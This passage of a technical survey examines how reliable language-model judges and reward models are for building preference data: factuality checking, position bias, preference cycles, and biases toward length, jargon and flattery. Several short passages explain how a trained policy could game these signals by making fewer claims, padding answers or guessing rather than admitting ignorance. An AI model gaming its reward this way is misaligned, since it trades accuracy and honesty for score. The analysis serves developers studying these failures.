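Training on biographies hurt the newer model more than it helped, and APEFT recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. Most of the loss came from questions that contain a false assumption, where accuracy fell from 82.9% to 56.0% after the biography training and recovered to 67.3% with APEFT. The biography training also raised precision on biographies from 86.4% to 91.9%, so a developer who tested only on biographies would have missed the decline.

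### Can a judge spot the accurate answer by reading alone?

Checking claims is worth the extra work only if an ordinary judge would often choose the less accurate answer. Two benchmarks help measure how often that happens.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they have a similar style and the judge cannot rely on presentation. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The 154 knowledge questions, taken from college-level exams in subjects such as law and chemistry, come closest to testing factual accuracy.

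A generative judge reads each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, while one that guessed once and kept its choice would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% overall and 50.6% on knowledge questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored highest, with 80.9% overall but only 67.5% on knowledge questions. Longer reasoning apparently helps more with answers a judge can work out than with those that depend on recalling facts.

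Tan and colleagues also had the judges answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 54.6% correctly, close to its score as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% in both roles. A judge without sources is therefore limited by its own knowledge, whereas VeriScore's model only has to compare the claim with the evidence.

A more recent comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers mostly open reward models. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 73.4% on JudgeBench, well above GPT-4o but below o3-mini. Neither comparison includes the frontier models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

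*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests factuality on 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some inaccurate answers arose naturally, and others came from models instructed to make subtle errors.

| Judge | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit (72B) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
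| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

A reward model must rank the accurate answer above all three others to get a question right. It would be right at least as often if it compared the accurate answer with only one of the others, so the small Skywork model would choose the accurate answer in at least 84.6% of such pairs.

These scores look much better than those on JudgeBench, partly because of how Malik and colleagues made the labels. Two language models independently judged whether each answer was accurate, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which the models agreed. This probably removed many of the hardest cases. Also, if both models missed an error, the answer would be labeled accurate, and a judge that missed the same error would get credit.

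The factuality score is still informative. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the models' factuality scores predicted their success better than their scores on any other part of RewardBench 2.

### When experts choose

Even people who can recognise the more accurate answer may choose on other grounds. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians who compared models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians picked the answer they preferred without knowing which model wrote it, and rated both answers from −2 to 2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. About 5,200 comparisons had complete ratings.

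| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. When two answers had different accuracy ratings, clinicians chose the one rated more accurate about 97% of the time. That figure may be too high because the same person gave both the preference and the ratings, so liking an answer could have raised its rating.

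The larger problem for training is the 36.9% of pairs with equal accuracy. A dataset that stores only the choice still marks one answer as better, and DPO learns from whatever decided the choice. Elhassan and colleagues found that preferred answers tended to be longer, and that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first group "surface" features, but an incomplete answer can be unsafe, for example if it leaves out a warning sign.

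Chen and colleagues use a threshold to drop ties, which are pairs whose answers have nearly equal precision. Elhassan and colleagues instead keep ties and reverse the preference when the rejected answer has the higher rating for accuracy or harmlessness. They used this method to rank models, not to train them. Their raters were people, so the study is only indirect evidence about model judges, though many of those judges learn from human preferences.

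### Costs and blind spots

Checking claims takes much more computation than scoring answers with a reward model, which needs only one short run per answer. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 40,000 answers (ten for each of 4,000 questions) one after another would take 56 days. Chen and colleagues ran many steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or a little over two days in total, but they used eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end graphics processors. Human checking would cost $160,000 at the $4 per answer that they cite.

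Precision also measures only what an answer contains. An answer about a medicine can have a precision of 1.0 and still omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. VeriScore proposes estimating completeness by dividing the number of supported claims by the median number of claims for that set of questions. Chen and colleagues rejected this because the median is a poor guide to how many facts a particular question needs, and the result can exceed 1. They count supported claims instead, which measures how much an answer contains but not whether it omits anything important.

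The score also gives every claim the same weight. An answer with 19 correct claims and one tenfold error in a dose scores 0.95. An answer with the right dose but four wrong dates among its 20 claims scores 0.80, so it becomes the rejected answer if the two are similar in length.

The evidence can be missing or wrong. If no web page supports a true claim about the mayor of a small town in the 1950s, that claim lowers precision just as a false one would. Many pages may also support a common myth. Training on such pairs could teach a policy to avoid obscure truths and repeat popular errors.

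A policy can also raise its precision by making only a few safe claims. The length rule and the extra 1 in the online reward both discourage this. But if the policy says only that it doesn't know, $F$ and $T$ are both 0 and the factual part of its online reward is 0, the same as for an answer with twenty false claims. A guess with one supported claim and nineteen false ones gets 0.05, so the factual reward is higher for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

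## Order swaps and preference cycles: testing whether a judge agrees with itself

VeriScore checks an answer against outside evidence, but a developer can also test a judge without evidence or human labels by looking for contradictions among its verdicts. One test swaps the order of the two answers and runs the judge again. Another has the judge compare three answers in pairs and looks for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

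A judge can pass both tests and still be inaccurate, as one that always picks the longer answer would. Failing is more informative because it shows that at least one of the judge's verdicts is wrong.

### What MT-Bench's 80% counted

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs.

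GPT-4 read each pair in both orders. If the same answer won both times, it counted as the winner. If the verdict flipped, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie. They then calculated agreement in two ways, shown here for the first part of each question:

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with flips as ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those where both named a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

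The well-known figure comes from the second row, which covers 859 of 1,343 votes. GPT-4 and the person therefore picked the same winner in about 730 cases, or 54% of all votes. The other agreements in the first row are cases where both called a tie.

By either count, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as a second person did, which supports the paper's main conclusion. But a developer who needs preference pairs can't use ties, so the 85% figure overstates how often a comparison produces a label that a person would confirm.

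The rate also depends on which models wrote the answers. It was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% when one model was much better, so the same judge would score higher on a benchmark with more pairs from unevenly matched models.

### What happened when the answers changed places

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had three judges compare them in both orders.

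| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining outputs were in the wrong format. Zheng and colleagues call the test challenging because the two answers were very similar, and sometimes even people could not tell which was better. The test also resembles preference training, where both candidates usually come from the same policy.

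GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers came from different models. It gave the same result in both orders for 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and for 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% in mathematics and coding to 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities.

Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer. After the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of the remaining flips favoured the second answer.

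Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. A developer who tunes a prompt only for consistency may therefore gain little accuracy. All three judges are long out of date, but later studies found the same kind of bias in newer models.

### Three measures of position bias

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used three measures to separate random variation from position bias. They analysed over 150,000 judgements by 15 judges on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software design benchmark.

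**Repetition stability** measures how often a judge repeats its verdict when the prompt stays exactly the same:

$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $n_j$ is the number of runs on prompt $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is how many of those runs chose option $k$. Verdicts of A, A and B on one prompt give 2/3.

Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times. With three runs and two options, at least two verdicts always match, so a judge that guessed at random would average 0.75 for consistency across runs. Most of the judges scored above 0.85, and the best scored above 0.95. Random variation therefore cannot explain most of the flips by the best judges.

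**Position consistency** is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

**Preference fairness** shows which position benefits from the flips. Let $p$ be the number of pairs where the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and $r$ the number where it favours whichever comes second. Shi and colleagues calculate

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p}$$

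and rescale the result to run from −1 (every pair flips towards the first answer) to 1 (every pair flips towards the second). The formula is simpler than it looks, because the right-hand side equals $r - p$. If 20 of 100 pairs flip, 15 towards the first answer and 5 towards the second, the raw score is −10 and the rescaled score is −0.10.

A score near 0 can mean that the judge rarely flips or that its flips are evenly split, so the measure is useful only alongside consistency.

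| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Llama-4-Scout's results, from an appendix on additional open models, show why repetition stability and order consistency need to be measured separately. On DevBench its repetition stability was 0.98, so it nearly always repeated its verdict on an identical prompt. Yet it picked the same answer in both orders for only 12% of pairs, and practically all its flips favoured the second answer. Its order consistency was much higher on MT-Bench, at 79%, so a developer has to test a judge on the kind of prompts it will label.

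### What predicted the bias

Shi and colleagues used regression to find which factors predicted consistency. With both benchmarks combined, the identity of the judge mattered most, followed by the difference in quality between the answers. The task and the model that wrote the answer had smaller effects, and length had almost none. A judge could still prefer longer answers, because choosing the longer answer in both orders counts as consistent.

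Their measure of the quality difference is partly circular, because it comes from the judge's own verdicts. They calculate each model's win rate against a fixed opponent, counting a flip as half a win, and take the distance from one half. If the model has $W$ consistent wins and $L$ consistent losses in $n$ comparisons, this distance is

$$\delta = \frac{|W - L|}{2n}$$

A judge that flips on every pair has $W = L = 0$, so the measured difference in quality is zero, however unequal the answers are. At least part of the link between small differences and frequent flips therefore comes from how the difference is measured. The near-perfect consistency on LLaMA-13B's answers in the MT-Bench study suggests that the link is also partly real, since people also rated that model far below GPT-3.5.

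### Preference cycles

Suppose three answers explain how to stop a bicycle's brakes from squealing. A is correct but terse, B is clear but contains a mistake, and C is thorough but badly organised. A judge might prefer A to B because of B's mistake, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more thorough. Each verdict has a sensible reason, but no ranking of the answers is consistent with all three.

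Preferences like these are called non-transitive, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent them. The margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A must add up to zero, but the verdicts require all three to be positive. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the loss on each pair is 0.69, the same as before training.

A judge that chose winners at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

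Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences are non-transitive on prompts from AlpacaEval. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, which should largely cancel a constant preference for one position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of triples were non-transitive when the three models differed clearly in ability, and 8.45% when all three were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.87% and 22.86% regardless of how closely the models were matched, close to the rate for random choices. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell which answers were better and relied on its biases instead.

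Counting violations ignores how large each one is. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73. Each margin is 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a margin of 2 between A and C, or a probability of 0.88. A judge that gives A a 0.49 probability of beating C violates transitivity, and so does one that gives 0.01. A judge that gives 0.55 does not, although it is also far from 0.88. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from the predicted probabilities. By this measure too, GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo.

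GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all prompts, showed no cycles among the 20 models ranked. Training data is less protected from cycles because each preference pair comes from a single prompt, so a cycle among that prompt's candidate answers can affect the label directly.

A low overall cycle rate can also hide prompts with many cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. For one document, Mistral-Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) that its eight summaries form.

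To improve the rankings, Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles. This did not consistently bring the rankings closer to people's rankings. Ranking summaries by their number of wins worked about as well, so cycles may be more useful for finding difficult prompts than for correcting verdicts.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) compiled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and tested language-model judges on this kind of question, including for transitivity. Simple linear models based on nine measures of quality, such as completeness and factuality, performed about as well as the judges. Such a linear model, like a reward model, can rank answers by a single score, which rules out cycles.

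### TrustJudge: using probabilities to break ties

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, a judge scores answer A higher than answer B when it grades them separately, but does not prefer A when it compares them. In the second, several of the judge's comparisons contradict one another. They may form a cycle, or A may tie with B and B with C, even though A beats C.

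They trace the first kind to coarse scores. On a five-point scale, two answers of different quality can both get a 4. Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. An answer with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 then gets 4.4, while one with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 gets 3.6. They also have the judge use a finer scale, such as 100 points, and convert the result back to the original scale.

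For comparisons, they add the probabilities from both orders and choose the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The most probable outcome changes with the order, so MT-Bench's rule would record a tie, but TrustJudge chooses A. A second version of TrustJudge keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, meaning the text is more predictable to the judge model.

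With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the rate of contradictions between scores and comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, and the rate of contradictions between comparisons fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. The second rate counts groups of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction, so it is naturally higher than a rate for triples.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the contradictions between comparisons involved ties. A method that produces fewer ties will therefore look more consistent even if its verdicts are no better. They also report that TrustJudge raised agreement with human-verified verdicts by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on the judge. But their measure counts every tie as wrong when the reference verdict has a winner, so picking a winner at random would also improve the result on tied pairs. A stronger test would compare TrustJudge with random tie-breaking.

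### The case for ignoring flips on close pairs

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that these tests can make good judges look bad. Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If the true scores of two texts differ by $\Delta$, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

With a gap of 0.2, the better text should win 55% of the time, and two independent verdicts would disagree about half the time. With a gap of 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and two independent verdicts would disagree only 9% of the time. A flip on the distant pair is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, and it damages the ranking more than a flip on the close pair, which is ordinary noise and little evidence about the judge. The usual consistency rate gives both flips the same weight.

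Brocai and Becker first tested this in a simulation. They created items with known scores, drew human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry model, and built judges that all agreed with those verdicts exactly 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. Judges that made more of their errors on pairs whose scores were far apart produced rankings that matched the true one less closely.

They then tested six small models on two collections of 200 school texts. In CLEAR, teachers compared reading passages and picked the one easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. Each judge compared texts in both orders, and the researchers turned its verdicts into a ranking. The table shows the results for CLEAR. The last column is the rank correlation with the teachers, where 1 means an identical order.

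| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Match with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.830 |

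Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet Gemma-3-4B's ranking was almost as good. Gemma-3-12B produced the best ranking, although it was less consistent than every other judge except Gemma-3-4B.

Across both collections, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the first correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But 0.56 is not negligible, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their analysis, with just 12 data points from six judges, could miss a moderate relationship. The evidence that distant pairs matter most is therefore stronger than the evidence that overall consistency is uninformative.

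The flips were also far from random. When GPT-5.4-mini flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on CLEAR and the second text 97% of the time on ASAP 2.0. These errors do little harm to the ranking because the researchers ran both orders, which turns a flip into a tie. A developer who always put the same kind of text first would not have that protection.

### Does the argument carry over to training data?

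Brocai and Becker tested rankings and did not train a policy on the verdicts, so applying their argument to preference pairs is inference.

Some of a judge's mistakes probably do little harm in training. If two answers are almost equally good, marking the wrong one as chosen teaches the policy to prefer an answer that is only slightly worse. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many prompts.

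But close pairs are probably more common in training data. In the MT-Bench study, for example, GPT-4 flipped on 35% of the pairs in which both answers came from GPT-3.5. A ranking also combines many comparisons of each text, while a preference pair may depend on a single comparison. Standard DPO then gives a pair with a true gap of 0.2 the same initial weight as a pair with a gap of 3.

The greatest risk comes from whatever decides the close calls. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 pairs are close in quality and 300 are far apart. The judge is right about all 300 but picks the longer answer in every close pair. If length is unrelated to quality, the judge picks the better answer in 300 + 350 = 650 pairs and the longer answer in 150 + 700 = 850. The labels match length more often than quality, so the policy can lower its loss by writing longer answers.

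Brocai and Becker draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case. They say a judge that is right about pairs far apart in quality and falls back on length for close ones is much better than a judge that does the reverse. This is reasonable for ranking texts of widely varying quality, but both judges could be unsuitable for training on similar answers.

Developers can avoid some close pairs by sampling several candidates and using only the best and worst, as Self-Rationale Calibration does. This widens the gap, but if all the candidates are similar, the best and worst will be too. The widest gap is also not always best for training, as Yuan and colleagues found with biographies. *S-SPPO* indirectly supports treating close pairs cautiously, since weakening the judge's preference between similar answers improved the trained model.

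A direct test would be to label the same prompts with one judge, build equally large datasets from close and distant pairs, and train a policy on each. Adding the same number of wrong labels to both datasets would show whether errors harm the policy more in close pairs or distant ones.

### Three ways to handle position bias

The precaution that takes the fewest judge calls is to shuffle the order of the answers and run the judge once per pair, but this leaves the errors in the labels as random noise. Three other methods are meant to remove the errors. The table assumes 10,000 pairs.

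| Repair | Judge runs | Pairs left | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | 20,000 | 10,000, minus exact ties | whether the two verdicts conflicted |
| Drop pairs that flip | 20,000 | 8,200 if consistency is 82%; 6,500 if it is 65% | mostly close pairs |
| Fit a position term | about 10,400 | 10,000 | differences in the bias from pair to pair |

Averaging a judge's outputs over both answer orders works best when the judge gives a score or probability, as R-Scorer does with its two-way scores. If the judge names only a winner, two conflicting verdicts average to a tie. Xu and colleagues found that for stronger judges, averaging probabilities over both orders reduced position bias more than assigning the order at random, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

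Averaging a judge's results over both orders gives slightly different answers for probabilities and scores. Suppose A's unbiased score is 0.5 higher than B's and the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever answer comes first. A's probability of winning is 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second, for an average of 0.60. Averaging the score differences before converting them to a probability gives exactly the unbiased value, 0.62, provided that the position bonus is the same in both orders.

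Averaging also hides disagreement. Scores of 1 and 1 in favour of A have the same average as 4 and −2, but the second result depends heavily on the order. A developer can keep both scores and use the difference between them as a warning.

**Dropping flipped pairs** is simple and works with any judge. MT-Bench's rule of counting flips as ties has the same effect for DPO. The main drawback is lost data. At the 55.4% reversal rate that *Who Judges Matters* reports for a panel from four model families, it would remove more than half of the pairs. Shi and colleagues warn that dropping pairs can leave too little data when a judge flips often, and that it does not fix the underlying bias.

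Discarding inconsistent pairs also changes the mix of subjects. If a dataset began with equal numbers of pairs from MT-Bench's eight categories, and the judge had the consistency rates reported for each, mathematics and coding together would grow from 25% to 33% of the data. Writing and the humanities together would shrink from 25% to 15%. A developer could correct this by collecting more pairs in the categories that shrank, at additional cost.

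Dropping pairs whose verdict flips when the answers swap places would remove many of the close pairs where the verdict is least informative. But it would keep any close pair that the judge decides by length, because the longer answer wins in both orders. In the example with 1,000 pairs, it would remove none of them.

**Fitting a position term** means estimating the bonus for coming first and subtracting it. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe a model that could do this for a panel of judges:

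$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

The left side is the log-odds that judge $j$ prefers answer A for item $i$ under condition $c$, such as the original or swapped order. The panel's underlying preference for A is $q_i$, the judge's sensitivity to it is $a_j$, and the judge's general lean towards A is $b_j$. The swap shifts the whole panel by $\delta_c$ and this judge by a further $\kappa_{jc}$. The remaining variation is $\epsilon_{ijc}$.

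Suppose answer A comes first in the original order, and the swap lowers a judge's log-odds for A by 1.6 on average. The bonus for coming first is half of that, 0.8. If the judge later gives a first answer a 60% chance of winning, that answer's log-odds are 0.41. Subtracting 0.8 leaves −0.39, or about 40%, so the second answer becomes the chosen answer.

After estimating the bonus, the developer needs only one run for each new pair. If the bonus varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, swapping 400 pairs estimates its average to within about 0.1. These 400 extra runs bring the total in the table to 10,400. The method needs the judge's verdict probabilities, and fitting Ba's full model also requires several judges.

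Ba and colleagues combined the model's position term with other signals to predict which panel verdicts were wrong, not to correct training labels. On data from Chatbot Arena, 34.3% of the panel's majority verdicts were wrong overall, compared with 19.5% in the half that their method rated least risky. This shows that the combined signals are useful, but not how much the position term contributes.

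A single correction will also fail if the bias changes between tasks. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, and GPT-5.4-mini's bias reversed between reading passages and student essays. A developer would need to estimate a separate bonus for each kind of task. With 20 tasks and 400 swapped pairs for each, the total rises to 18,000 runs, which removes most of the saving over running every pair twice.

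## Flattery, Fluff, and Fog: preferences for length, jargon and agreement

Order swaps and searches for cycles cannot expose a judge that always picks the longer answer. Counting how often it picks the longer answer isn't enough either, because longer answers are often more complete. A better test changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that are common in text from language models:

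- Length: more words without more substance
- Structure: lists instead of prose
- Jargon: technical terms that the reader doesn't need
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user or flattering them
- Vagueness: many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest approach is to have a language model add jargon to an answer, then see whether the judge scores the new version higher. But the language model also makes unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, so the judge may be rewarding better spelling.

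Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The model first adds the feature, then removes it from the version it has just written. Both versions now have corrected spelling, so the estimated effect of the feature is the average of

$$R(x, y_{\text{with}}) - R(x, y_{\text{without}})$$

where $R$ is the judge's score, $y_{\text{with}}$ is the first rewrite and $y_{\text{without}}$ is the second.

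Suppose the original answer scores 1.0, correcting its spelling adds 0.4 and adding jargon subtracts 0.1. The first rewrite scores 1.3, so comparing it with the original makes jargon appear to add 0.3. The second rewrite scores 1.4, and comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of jargon, −0.1.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The model's other changes to the answer must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must be the same whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that lengthens "take the tablets with food" may add that the tablets can upset an empty stomach, and may delete that fact when it shortens the answer. A judge that prefers the longer version could then be rewarding the extra fact rather than the length.

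### What the judges chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature, and GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers compared the pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration, used here in an unusual sense, is the share in which the judge disagrees with the human majority. If a judge picks the padded answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the human majority picks it in 34, miscalibration can be anywhere from 26% to 94%, depending on how many of those pairs are the same.

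Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, gave these average results:

| Feature | Reward models chose the altered version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. Across all five features, they disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

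For jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. Two unrelated sets of choices with these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models did no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

The two kinds of judge differed on sycophancy. The generative judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it less often than people did.

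The human judgments used as the standard are noisy, especially for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on the length pairs, but they count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. All three people therefore agreed on only about 16% of those pairs, compared with 57% for vagueness.

Some pairs may also differ in more than one feature. In the printed example of vagueness, the specific answer is prose, while the vague one is a series of points with headings, so a judge could have chosen the vague answer for its structure.

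### Traces in the training data

All four reward models learned from the same public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs for the five features. When only one answer contained a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could lower its training loss slightly by favouring either feature.

On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

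This explanation fits the preference for lists better than the preference for length. In the training data, the correlation between length and the labels was about the same as on the rewritten pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. The models must have picked up their preference for length in some other way, perhaps from the language models they were built on. Training a new reward model on balanced data would show how much the imbalances matter.

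### Repair with counterfactual pairs

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues created more training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, while keeping the original chosen answer as the chosen one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

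| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models chose padded answers less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed with people more about which ones to reject. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain.

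Training on vagueness, jargon and length together also reduced the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and the skew for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

The new training pairs do not isolate the feature, because the two answers also differ in content and GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected one. A reward model could partly learn to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting style. This shortcut should not help much in the test, where both answers are rewrites. But the training and test pairs used the same rewriting instructions, so the results don't show how the repaired models score padding or jargon from other writers.

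Sycophancy was different because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. Reducing their skew further therefore moved them away from the human standard, though a developer who wants a policy that flatters less would still count this as an improvement.

### Does comparing answers make the bias worse?

Reading two answers together can help a judge find a small but important difference, as with the rice answers in the discussion of PairRanker. It can also draw attention to a difference that doesn't matter. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *The Comparative Trap*.

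They used 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. They also used 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench, where the answers are not designed to mislead. Each judge either compared the two answers directly or scored them separately, with the higher score winning.

Their remedy, PRePair, combines the two approaches. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers and both analyses and picks a winner. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

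| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, compared | LLMBar, PRePair | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, compared | MT-Bench, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Every judge did worse on the adversarial pairs when it compared the answers directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 16 points but GPT-4o lost only 2, so the effect may be small in stronger judges.

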